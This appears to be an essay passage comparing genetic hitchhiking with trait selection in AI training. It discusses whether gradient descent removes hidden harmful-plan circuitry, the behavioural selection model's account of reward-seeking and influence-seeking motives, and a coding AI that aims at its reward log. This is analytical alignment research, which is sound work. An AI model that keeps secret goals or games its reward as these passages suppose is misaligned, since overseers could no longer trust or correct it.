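Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the optimistic version of this argument in 2023. Suppose a network contains circuitry for a secret harmful plan that doesn't improve the training score. They argued that gradient descent will take this circuitry apart and reuse it for something that does, so the plan can't last.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objected that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain doesn't necessarily overwrite it, even over millions of thoughts. A commenter on the post asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and said the optimistic argument needs only some form of optimisation that works directly on a system's insides, as gradient descent does. The brain example therefore shows that learning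 systems in general don't clear out unused desires, but leaves open whether gradient descent does. Another reply to the essay, which fits the results on coinciding features better, is that many different behaviours are consistent with the same training data and people want only some of them.

How well the optimistic argument works depends on when the circuitry runs and how it affects the answers. If it runs on training examples and makes the answers worse, gradient descent weakens it. If it runs and makes no difference, training may reuse it, but only if a small change would lower the loss. That can take a long time, as it did for the neurons that specialised in the spurious feature in Qiu and colleagues' networks. If the circuitry runs only on inputs that never appear in training, only weight decay weakens it. If it is a shortcut, training strengthens it.

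In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a causal approach to predicting which cognitive patterns training will favour. Cognitive patterns are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. To make a prediction, one draws a causal diagram, works out which actions a pattern would lead the AI to take, and traces how far those actions cause the pattern to gain influence. The model tracks what Sober calls "selection for".

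In this model, a pattern can be a driver even if it aims at something that has no effect on training. Suppose a pattern in a coding AI aims for a high number in the log file that records the AI's reward. Editing the file would not strengthen the pattern, because training doesn't read the file. But if the easiest way to get a high number is to pass the tests, the pattern makes the AI pass them, which raises the real reward too. Training then strengthens the pattern because it led the AI to pass the tests.

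Several aims can lead to the same behaviour throughout training. Mallen and Shlegeris give three kinds that could all earn the maximum reward: wanting reward itself or something close to it, wanting a long-term goal for which influence is useful, and a patchwork of narrower habits that together produce high-scoring behaviour. This is the problem of coinciding traits again, but the traits are motives instead of colours. Selection can't choose between the aims, so their model adds a prior, which covers everything else that makes some patterns likelier than others, such as simplicity, speed and the habits the trained model picked up from human text.

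A pure passenger does nothing to cause its own spread, so the causal part of the model would give it no chance of gaining influence. That part would not have predicted the trait in Soubki and colleagues' table or the animal preferences that models acquired from number sequences. One could attribute such traits to the prior, but the prior has no term for covariance with reward, which made the table's trait spread.

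### Four points of comparison

A comparison between hitchhiking and training needs two columns for training, because a shortcut and a passenger trait in rewarded answers behave differently:

| | Hitchhiking allele | Shortcut | Passenger trait in rewarded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ties it to a driver? | A nearby site on the same chromosome | Nothing, as it needs no driver | Appearing in the same answers |
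| Does it add to the score? | No, and it may lower it | Yes, while the correlation holds | No |
| Does the same one appear in every run? | Rarely | Usually | Often, from the same starting model |
| Does later selection remove it? | Only if it is harmful and another version remains | Only if examples break the correlation | Only if some answers lack it and score higher |

Recombination weakens the association between linked alleles at a steady rate, set by the distance between them and not by their effects. A passenger trait is correlated with correct answers because of the model's own habits, so the correlation can weaken or strengthen as training changes those habits. A shortcut is correlated with the target itself, often because of how the data was collected, as with the side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays.

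The difference matters when trying to remove the trait. Removing a hitchhiker, such as the *ELO1* mutation or a compliment, does not reduce fitness or the training score, but removing a shortcut, such as the X-ray model's use of the urgency rating, lowers the training score.

Chance determines which neutral alleles hitchhike, so another run of evolution would usually carry different passengers to high frequency. Lang and colleagues therefore looked for drivers among genes that had mutated in several yeast populations. By that test, shortcuts look like drivers. Networks with different random starting weights tend to learn the same simple feature, because the data and the network's design favour it each time. In reinforcement learning, a trait that the starting model already associates with good answers should spread in most runs, though chance in sampling also affects the outcome.

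Training can start to remove a shortcut sooner than selection can remove a fixed allele. Once an allele reaches 100%, selection has no alternative version to favour. If a mutation restores the old version in one copy out of 100 million per generation, a population of 10,000 individuals with two copies each produces a restored copy about once in 5,000 generations, and chance eliminates most of those. A network's weight never becomes fixed in this way and can fall as easily as it rose, so the first batch of counterexamples starts to weaken a shortcut, though slowly if the network is already confident.

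Traits of answers can become fixed, however. Suppose a model opens 99.9% of its answers with a compliment, and its developers subtract a penalty for compliments. GRPO compares eight answers to the same question, and if all eight contain a compliment, the penalty lowers every reward equally and leaves the advantages unchanged. Only about 0.8% of groups would include an answer without one, so a penalty of any size would rarely affect training until the developers made the model write some answers that open differently.
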